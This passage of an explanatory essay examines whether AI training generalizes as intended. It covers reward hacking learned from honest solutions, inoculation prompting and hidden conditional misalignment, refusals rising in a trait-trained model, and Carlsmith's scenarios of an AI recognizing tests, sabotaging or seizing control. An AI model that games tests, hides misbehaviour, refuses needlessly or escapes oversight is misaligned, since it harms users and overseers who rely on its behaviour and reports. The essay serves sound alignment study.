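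Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, produced the reverse effect. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with an instruction that encouraged hacking, sampled ten attempts at each problem, and kept only honest solutions. They then removed the instruction and fine-tuned models on these solutions, including the written reasoning. GPT-4o-mini hacked more afterwards, although its training data contained no hacks.

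Undetected hacks among the solutions are one possible explanation. A language model had judged the solutions, so Azarbal and colleagues also inspected many of the 146 examples themselves and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had first seen the effect in a multiple-choice version, which needed no judge because the models chose between an honest program and a hack.

The reasoning is a better explanation. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. So the model was learning to think about the tests, even though every final program it trained on solved the problem honestly. Azarbal and colleagues had not yet trained a model on the final programs alone, which would help show how much of the effect comes from the reasoning.

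Models can also pick up traits from data produced by a closely related model, even when the data seem unrelated to the trait. This may have contributed, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the effect also appeared in other models. After training on the same data, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. But every model hacked more than it did after training on honest solutions with the instruction left in place.

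Correct labels reduced hacking in two of the models, but the result shows that a label on the final program does not assess the reasoning, which the training also reinforces. All 146 examples were good feedback in the sense that they rewarded good outputs, but many were bad feedback if the outputs also had to be produced for good reasons. A developer who relies on correct labels to convey an intent has to decide whether the intent covers how the model reaches its answers.

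Azarbal and colleagues call this change of prompt between producing an answer and training on it recontextualization. Developers can also use it to improve behaviour, as Dubiński and colleagues describe, by collecting answers under an instruction that discourages misbehaviour and training on them under one that permits it:

| Method | Instruction when the answers were produced | Instruction in training | Result |
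|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting, supervised | None in particular | Requests misbehaviour | Less misbehaviour |
| Inoculation prompting in Anthropic's reinforcement learning | Permits hacking | Permits hacking | Less misalignment elsewhere |
| Perfect-labels experiment | Encourages hacking | None | More hacking than with the instruction kept |
| Recontextualization as a remedy | Discourages misbehaviour | Permits misbehaviour | More resistance to misbehaving |

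### Habits tied to the prompt

Inoculated models may also have learned the unwanted behaviour but show it only when a prompt resembles the ones used in training. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalization. They found that even an arbitrary instruction, kept the same throughout training, can stop traits, including wanted ones, from appearing when the instruction is absent. Varying the wording sometimes brought the wanted traits back, but it often made inoculation much worse at suppressing the unwanted ones.

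Dubiński and colleagues found such hidden misalignment in several models, including some trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. GPT-4.1 models trained this way gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 7.1% of their answers were misaligned when the same questions were presented as class material. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero in both cases. The effect was nearly absent in GPT-4o, at 0.3%.

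A more extreme experiment used a dataset with 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. After ordinary training, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same answer format as those examples. Adding the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" during training nearly eliminated this in most runs when the model was tested without the instruction. When it was tested with the instruction, the rate was close to 100%. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often made the model identify as Hitler again.

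Conditionalization cannot fully explain the effect of inoculation, however. In both original papers, unrelated instructions worked less well than relevant ones, which would not happen if any fixed instruction were enough. Tan and colleagues' models also still wrote flawed code without the instruction, so not everything they learned depended on its presence. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* reports that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.3% or less in three models. Inoculation worked better than placebo instructions, and some of the protection remained when the instruction was present in the test.

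Both effects therefore seem to occur, in proportions that vary with the setup. In some of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, training on the model's own answers and including its reasoning both reduced the hidden misbehaviour, which may help explain Anthropic's better results. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate of misaligned answers under the original training instruction fell from 18.4% to 3.1% when the training data included reasoning.

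Under either explanation, the answers alone did not determine what the model learned. But the explanations predict different behaviour in untested situations. A model that never learned a trait and a model that shows it only after certain phrases will both pass a test with ordinary prompts, just as the glass rule and the sticker rule both passed at the first depot. To tell the models apart, a tester has to guess which phrases matter, and the Hitler experiment suggests that this can be hard.

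### Rewarding beneficial traits

Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI used a complementary design, keeping the conversations the same and changing the reward. They had a language model write realistic conversations in twelve domains, including health, law and engineering. The conversations tested fifteen traits, such as truthfulness, openness to correction and fairness. Each conversation came with its own criteria for a good answer. In one, a manager wants brighter status lights on 620 warehouse robots within 50 minutes, and a good answer avoids updating the whole fleet for a cosmetic gain. The paper does not specify who or what applied these criteria during training.

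The researchers replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. They wanted the training to improve performance on 53 independently built evaluations, which had their own tasks and grading methods. Some used criteria written by doctors, and others measured deception or reward hacking. The new model did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

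For another model, the researchers used only health conversations for the 5% and left the other 95% of the training data unchanged. This model did better than the ordinary one on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. Its score for avoiding hacks on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400. Good behaviour spread from one narrow area to others, which is the opposite of emergent misalignment.

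The most informative comparison was with a model trained on the original conversations but rewarded for general helpfulness and following instructions instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. Both models were trained on the same conversations, so the gains came from rewarding the traits. Changing an answer's stated purpose can change what a model learns, but so can changing only the reward.

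### Which difference is an improvement

None of these comparisons requires a true reward for training. A researcher can train two models, count how often each answers in Spanish, and show that the instruction made a difference without a view on which language is better. This avoids part of the problem of defining the intent because the result is a fact about the two models, but calling one model closer to the intent still requires a standard.

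Developers need that standard even to choose an instruction. Wichers and colleagues acknowledge that developers must know the unwanted behaviour before training to describe it. A company that wants Spanish answers would inoculate against capitals, and one that wants capitals would inoculate against Spanish.

Whether the method appears to work can also depend on how sycophancy is measured. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which a user proposes a correct solution to a mathematics problem and the model praises it. They then measured how often the model confirmed wrong solutions. Most instructions telling the model that the user was correct reduced this rate. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* requires the model to reject the false claim and also give the right answer, and inoculation rarely met that standard. A model that stops agreeing with the user but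 does not correct the mistake would count as a success only under the first measure.

OpenAI's traits involve similar choices. For example, a military commander might not always want "anti-hierarchy governance", which favours open criteria and shared decisions over prestige and dominance. In their announcement of the study, Jagadeesh and colleagues write that the traits are not meant to settle which values AI should have, and that this question requires public deliberation.

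The trained model also refused more often, with refusals rising from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday chats. Refusals do not explain most of the gains, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations when the researchers counted only cases that neither model had refused. But on a test of whether a model encourages unhealthy emotional reliance, the score reached its maximum while refusals rose from 7% to 40%, which a lonely user who wanted to talk might not consider an improvement.

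## Can the intended generalization be measured without assuming it?

A different standard of what was intended can reverse the verdict on the same model.

Suppose a software firm's labeller marks support tickets as urgent or not urgent, and the firm trains a language model, the student, on her marks. To test the student, the firm has both of them mark 1,000 new tickets, then phones every customer to find out who really needed help at once. The labeller's marks match the customers' needs on 850 tickets and the student's on 930:

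| | Student right | Student wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Labeller right | 820 | 30 |
| Labeller wrong | 110 | 40 |

A copy of the same model trained on the customers' real needs gets 950 tickets right. This ceiling is 100 tickets above the labeller's score. The student gets 80 more tickets right than the labeller, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 80/100, or 0.8.

But perhaps the labeller is about to retire, and the firm wanted a model to continue her practice, including the favours she does for old customers. The student agrees with her on 860 tickets, the 820 they both got right and the 40 they both got wrong. Her own labels are all correct by this standard, 1,000 out of 1,000, so there is no gap for the student to recover. The 110 tickets that counted as improvements now count as errors, although the student's answers haven't changed.

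The other definitions also need something from outside the data. In the table, the proxy reward is agreement with the labeller, and the true reward is agreement with customers' needs unless stated otherwise.

| Kind of definition | Verdict on the student | What it takes as given |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural: PGR | 0.8 for customers' needs, no gap for the labeller's practice | The answer key |
| Behavioural: hackable rewards | Hackable, since copying the labeller would raise the proxy return from 860 to 1,000 and lower the true return from 930 to 850 | The true reward |
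| Behavioural: hacking relative to a reference policy | Not hacking if the reference is an old keyword filter that got 800 right | The true reward and the reference policy |
| Behavioural: goal misgeneralization | Does not apply if the firm wanted customers' needs, because much of the feedback was wrong | What counts as correct feedback, and the objective's value on new tickets |
| Representational: intent alignment | None from these counts | Who speaks for the firm, and a way to detect motives |
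| Representational: direct translator or human simulator | None from these counts | Which concept is the right one, and a way to find it in the network |
| Counterfactual: what the manager would have marked | 930 right if she would have phoned the customers, 860 if she would have deferred to the labeller | Whom to ask, what to show them and how long they get |

The shared errors provide a little evidence about the student's internal workings. If its errors were independent of the labeller's, about 15% of its 70 errors (10 or 11) would fall on tickets she also got wrong, but 40 do. The student may have learned some of her mistakes, or some tickets may be hard for anyone to judge from the text.

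### The circularity argument

The argument that no measurement can avoid assuming the intent has three premises:

1. A finite training signal fits many rules that give different answers in new cases.
2. To pick out the intended rule, a researcher needs further information about what the designer wanted.
3. That information, whether it consists of labels, instructions or an interview, is itself a finite signal that people can interpret in more than one way.

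If all three are true, collecting more signals never shows which generalization was intended. At some point the researcher must adopt an interpretation that the signals do not justify, and the measurement then depends on that interpretation.

The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated the problem of diverging rules with the invented word "grue". In one common version, something is grue if it is green before a certain time and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined before that time is both green and grue, so the same observations support the prediction that emeralds will stay green and the prediction that they will turn blue. Similarly, the student might mark tickets by customers' needs until the firm's next product launch and do the opposite afterwards, and no earlier ticket could reveal this. Goodman's solution was to prefer words that people have long used successfully in predictions,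 such as "green". This solution relies on people's habits rather than on anything about the emeralds.

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) raises a deeper problem, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" this person has always meant "quus":

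x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

The answer that fits the person's past use would then be 5. The person could reply that they learned a general rule for adding, but the sceptic can give the words of that rule a strange interpretation too.

Goodman's puzzle is about what to predict from limited evidence. Kripke's sceptic asks what fact makes it true that a person meant plus, even if that person has a perfect memory and fully knows their own mind. If there is no such fact, the labeller has no definite intent for new tickets that anyone could discover or measure.

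In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the argument to language models. The training data correspond to the person's past sums. Good results on new kinds of test questions do not establish which rule a model has learned, because those questions are also a finite set.

### Three replies to Kripke's sceptic

One reply is that people mean plus if they are disposed to answer with the sum, even for sums nobody ever asks them. Counterfactual definitions of intent have the same form, since they define the intended mark as the one the labeller would give.

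The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three problems with this reply. First, some numbers are so large that a person would die before taking them in, so no one is disposed to add them. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If Smith always forgets to carry, she answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19, and if her dispositions determine what she means, 28 is correct. In the same way, the labeller's 150 errors become correct if her dispositions define "urgent". Third, a disposition describes what someone will do, but the meaning of "plus" seems to determine what they ought to do.

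Philosophers have tried to defend the reply by idealizing the person. Simon Blackburn points out that a glass is disposed to break on the distant star Alpha Centauri, even though nobody will ever take it there. A person's disposition to add might also extend to enormous numbers. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas the person might need a brain the size of the universe. What someone would say with such a brain does not show what they are disposed to say now. The same objection applies to idealizing a labeller as someone who can reflect without limit.

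Jared Warren handles the problem of mistakes by counting only what people say in normal conditions, when they are clear-headed and free of interference. But a clear-headed person who answers 125 might mean plus and be right, or mean quus and be wrong. To rule out the second possibility, Warren would apparently have to include among the normal conditions that the person means plus, which is what those conditions were supposed to explain. A firm would make the same mistake by defining the intended mark as the one its labeller would give if she judged correctly.

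David Lewis argued instead that plus is the more natural thing to mean, because adding goes on in the same way when the numbers get large and "quadding" doesn't. Critics doubt that one notion of naturalness could cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. They also point out that people know what they mean without working out which interpretation is most natural.

Lewis's reply gives a reason to set aside a student that will reverse its marks after the product launch. But it helps little in choosing between "what the customer needs" and "what the labeller would mark", since neither rule contains an arbitrary switch. Choosing between the glass rule and the sticker rule is difficult for the same reason. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity, a related idea, cannot even distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

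In his own solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, Kripke stops looking for a fact about the individual. People may say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with the community's often enough, especially on easy sums. The labeller belongs to such a community, because her colleagues would object if she started marking every question about invoices as urgent. Barman et al. point out that a model taking a test has no such community, only a benchmark, which they call "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". The firm could narrow this difference by having staff correct the student every day, but the staff could correct only the mistakes they recognized.

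The circularity argument shows that finite tests cannot prove which rule a model has learned. A test can still make some rules much less plausible than others if the researcher accepts some assumptions, and those assumptions can often be checked separately. The philosopher Marcus Arvan draws a much stronger conclusion from problems of this kind, calling alignment "a fool's errand" in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, a January 2025 opinion piece in Scientific American. The circularity argument does not support that conclusion. If it did, it would also imply that nobody can teach a child to add, because a child sees a finite number of sums. Kripke himself called the conclusion that words have no meaning "insane and intolerable".

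### Where the circle enters a measurement

A measurement can become circular when people redefine its target to fit it. Suppose the firm adopts its 1,000 tickets as an official test, engineers build models to do well on it, and managers gradually start using "urgent" to mean whatever the best model flags. A high score then guarantees success because the test helped define it. *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) calls this the circularity problem and distinguishes it from two more familiar ones. In data contamination, test questions leak into the training data. In Goodhart's law, people pursue a measure until it stops tracking a fixed target, whereas in the circularity problem the target changes to fit the measure. The danger is probably greater for a broad term such as "reasoning" than for a specific question such as whether a customer could log in.

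The definition may be sound and the evidence circular. Suppose the firm wants to know customers' real needs but saves money by phoning only those whose tickets the labeller marked as urgent. It accepts her mark for the rest. Suppose also that her 150 errors were 100 urgent tickets she missed and 50 false alarms, and that the student corrected 70 of the missed tickets and 40 of the false alarms. The answer key now contains her 100 missed tickets as "not urgent". By this key, she gets 950 right. The student loses credit for the 70 urgent tickets it caught, and has 110 apparent errors instead of 70:

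| Answer key | Labeller | Student |
|---|---|---|
| Firm phones every customer | 850 right | 930 right |
| Firm phones only customers she marked as urgent | 950 right | 890 right |

The student looks worse than the labeller because her mistakes helped to write the key.

Researchers can also rely on the answer when they tune a method, as Laidlaw and colleagues did when they chose a penalty strength and Mallen and colleagues did when they chose a layer to probe. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) discusses researchers who use language models to label documents for economics studies. Changing the model or the prompting strategy can alter an estimate's size, statistical significance and even sign, and the concept being measured doesn't determine which to choose. If the support firm tries ten prompts for an AI judge and keeps the one that agrees best with the labeller, it has built her practice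 into the judge. Testing the judge on new tickets would show whether the prompt suited only the old ones, but not whether her practice was the right standard.

Using several AI judges may not help, because they may have learned from similar signals. *The Measurement Revolution?* warns that leading models have similar architectures and overlapping training data, and that their developers tune them towards similar answers. Suppose two judges each get 100 of the 1,000 tickets wrong:

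| | Tickets both get wrong | Tickets they agree on | Share of agreed marks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 10 | 820 | 1.2% |
| Mostly shared errors | 80 | 960 | 8.3% |

The judges with shared errors agree more often, but their agreement is less trustworthy, so a firm that saw only agreement rates would prefer the worse pair.

### Tasks with a known answer

Experimenters can avoid these problems by specifying the intent before they begin, as in the gridworld and quirky model experiments. Mathematics can also provide the standard. The rule for addition determines the sum of two numbers of any length, so nobody has to ask a labeller.

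Barman and colleagues used this fact to test language models. The models added almost perfectly when the numbers were no longer than those in their training data, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Six remedies from earlier research often extended the range of lengths the models could handle, but none removed the collapse. People who know how to add also make more mistakes with longer numbers, so errors alone do not show that a model lacks the rule. Barman and colleagues argue that a rule-follower's accuracy should decline gradually, and that a sudden drop suggests the models had learned patterns that held only for familiar lengths.

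Another proposed test is whether a model can state a rule. It used 214 school mathematics problems, each paired with a variant that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. The model had to write a general formula for the original problem and apply it to the variant. A correct formula is better evidence than a correct answer because it covers indefinitely many numbers. But the sceptic's point applies here too, since a model could write the right formula and still misapply it to numbers outside the test.

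Such experiments can show whether a method recovers a known intent. To rely on the method elsewhere, a developer has to assume that the unknown intent and the labeller's errors resemble those in the experiment. The rule for addition gives the right answer even for numbers that nobody has ever added, but there is no comparable rule for deciding whether a complaint about a product the firm has not invented yet will be urgent.

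### Experts in place of future overseers

A more realistic design uses experts to stand in for an overseer who does not exist yet. The alignment researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed it in 2021 and called it sandwiching, because the model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. Suppose the student can diagnose faults better than the firm's new employees but not as well as its senior engineers. The new employees try to get good marks from the student by any method except asking the engineers. They might have a second model criticize its answers, or split each ticket into simpler questions. The engineers then grade the result.

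If the engineers find that the new employees' method raised the number of correct marks from 850 to 930, the method worked on tickets that its users could not have judged unaided. This is stronger evidence than a test on tickets they could check themselves. Using the engineers' grades to test the method is not circular, as long as nobody used those grades to develop it.

The experiment still assumes that the engineers' judgement is the right standard. The engineers know more about faults than the new employees do, but both groups may make the same mistake about what matters, such as assuming that an outage at a large client is always urgent. The grades would not reveal a shared mistake.

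A developer must also assume that the gap between novices and experts resembles the gap between people and much more capable AI systems. The two may differ because a senior engineer could eventually explain a fault to a new employee, while a future system might rely on concepts that no person has. In an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects that using less capable helpers to check an AI's work could fail when the difference in ability is large. He asks whether a giant team of average online workers could evaluate research in string theory.

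### What the history of thermometers suggests

Scientists faced a similar circular problem when they learned to measure temperature, as the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang describes in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). NYU's lecture notes on the book state the problem in general terms. A scientist wants to know a quantity X, such as temperature, but can observe only another quantity Y, such as the height of a column of mercury. The scientist therefore needs a law X = f(Y), but testing that law would require knowing X already.

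Early thermometers showed that this mattered. Makers marked 0 where water froze and 100 where it boiled. When a mercury thermometer read 50, one filled with alcohol read 44 and one filled with water read 26. All three agreed at the two calibration points, just as the glass rule and the sticker rule agreed on every parcel at the first depot.

Even the thermometer's fixed points were hard to establish. Granados Mateo recounts in *How scientists made temperature measurable* that the Genevan scholar Jean-André De Luc spent four weeks shaking a flask to remove air from water, which then reached 112.2°C before it boiled. Scientists had to specify the pressure, the vessel and the position of the thermometer before they could use boiling as a standard, and they eventually found the steam more reliable than the water. The firm's answer key needs similar care, because "what the customer needed" may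 depend on who phones, when, and what they ask.

In the 1840s, the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to compare thermometers without knowing the true temperature. He varied the construction of each type of thermometer and checked whether the readings still agreed. At about 350°C, two mercury thermometers made with different glass read 360.5 and 354.0. Air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within about 0.3 degrees of each other. This gave Regnault good reason to stop trusting mercury at high temperatures, though it did not prove that air thermometers were correct.

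His test assumes that an object has only one temperature at a time. It may also be inconclusive, because two types of thermometer could each be consistent but disagree with each other. The firm could apply the same test by training several students with different random seeds. Widely varying marks would show that the training method was unreliable. If the marks agreed, the students might all be detecting customers' needs, or they might all be imitating the labeller.

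Agreement is more informative when the instruments work in different ways. In 1837, Claude Pouillet measured the freezing point of mercury as −40.5°C with a thermocouple, which turns heat into an electric current. He had checked the thermocouple against an air thermometer. Six alcohol thermometers came within half a degree of its reading, and a wrong assumption about how alcohol expands would not have affected the thermocouple. To get similar evidence, the firm could compare the student's marks with customers' phone calls, records of system failures and the number of customers who later cancelled. Agreement among three language models would be weaker evidence because, like three mercury thermometers, they could share the same errors.

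An instrument can also fail without warning when people use it outside the range where they checked it. In Siberia between 1733 and 1743, Johann Gmelin recorded a temperature of −120°F and trusted it because a thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses", but the mercury had frozen. The potter Josiah Wedgwood's kilns were too hot for mercury, so he measured how much pieces of clay shrank. He converted his scale to Fahrenheit by using the expansion of a piece of silver to link the two scales. By his conversion, cast iron melted at almost 18,000°F, while the modern figure is about 2,100 to 2,200°F.

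According to NYU's notes, Chang argues that the methods of Wedgwood's critics were no better established than his, and that their main advantage was that they agreed with each other. Chang proposes two requirements for extending a measure. The new measure should agree with the old one where both apply, and it should fit whatever the concept already means in the new range. For example, people already knew that a hotter kiln melts more metals. For tasks that nobody can judge, developers may be able to meet the first requirement, but they may have few such facts to test the second against.

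### Correcting the standard gradually

Chang argues that scientists escaped the circle through "epistemic iteration", in which they start with a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to learn something, and then correct the standard. In the HPS Podcast's *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang gives the example of bodily sensation. People first trusted a tube of liquid because the liquid rose when they felt warmer, but later they trusted the tube more than the feeling. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water, it feels cold to the first hand and warm to the second, while the tube gives one reading.

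The firm could similarly start with the labeller's marks. It would train the student, phone only the 140 customers on whose tickets the student and the labeller disagree, and correct the labeller's marks where she was wrong. That would take 140 calls instead of 1,000 and fix 110 of her errors. Her marks would then be right on 960 tickets, ten more than the ceiling. The firm could then retrain the student and revise its written guidelines.

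The 40 shared errors would remain, because the student and the labeller agree on them. If the firm phoned a random 100 of the 860 customers whose tickets the two label the same way, it would find about five of these errors. It can check this way because the customers know what they needed. If the firm instead wanted to preserve the labeller's practice, the 110 corrections would be mistakes, so gradual correction also requires first deciding what to correct towards.

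The process may fail. Chang mentions alchemy as a starting point that turned out to be a dead end, so people had to begin again. When the process succeeds, it produces a stable standard, though Chang does not claim that the standard approaches an absolute truth. NYU's notes quote Chang's view that truth "cannot serve as a usable criterion" for judging scientific progress, so scientists look for improvements in qualities such as consistency and precision. That is enough for many scientific purposes but less reassuring for alignment, because a human simulator could also be consistent and precise.

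Intent also differs from temperature in ways that make correction harder. A manager may have no single answer for a case she has never considered, so Regnault's assumption may not hold. Unlike mercury, an AI system may also recognize that it is being tested and behave well only for that reason.

### Situations that nobody can safely test

Gradual correction also requires that people survive their mistakes, and Carlsmith considers situations in which they might not. Carlsmith distinguishes between safe and dangerous inputs. On safe inputs, developers can watch what an AI system does and retrain it if it misbehaves. On dangerous inputs, the system has a real chance to escape human control, and developers rely on it to refuse to take that chance. They cannot test whether it will refuse, because a failed test would be catastrophic. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for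 mistakes".

People sometimes make such judgements with confidence. Carlsmith is sure that a close friend would not commit murder if given the chance, although the friend has never had one. Developers also only need a system to behave well on the dangerous inputs it will actually meet.

To show how safe tests can help, Carlsmith imagines a button that gives an AI more computing power. The button would be useful for almost any task, but developers train the AI not to press it. They want to know whether it will still leave the button alone when it first talks to fans of the Miami Dolphins, an American football team. They could leave conversations with fans of three other teams out of training, then test the AI on those fans. If it never pressed the button, they would have strong reason to expect the same with Dolphins fans, provided the AI was not deliberately misleading the developers.

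This works because Dolphins fans differ from other fans in much the same way that other fans differ from one another. But a real opportunity to seize power may not resemble any change that developers can study safely. They could try to trick a system into believing it has such an opportunity, but a very capable system might recognize the deception. Carlsmith thinks that a better understanding of systems' internal workings would help, but suspects that some uncertainty about the real case will always remain.

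In these extreme cases, the intent is mostly clear. Carlsmith points out that sabotage and attempts to take over the world would flagrantly violate almost any reasonable instructions. Developers can therefore know what they want without settling what the labeller meant by "urgent", but they still have to assume that good behaviour on safe inputs will carry over to these cases.

Developers face both problems at once when an AI system produces work that nobody can evaluate, such as a long research programme in an unfamiliar field. Carlsmith expects that people would have to judge the process that produced the work instead of the work. Developers could check their methods for reading that process on simpler research, where experts know whether the system's reasoning was sound. They would then have to rely on those methods outside the range where they had checked them, as Gmelin did with his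 thermometer.
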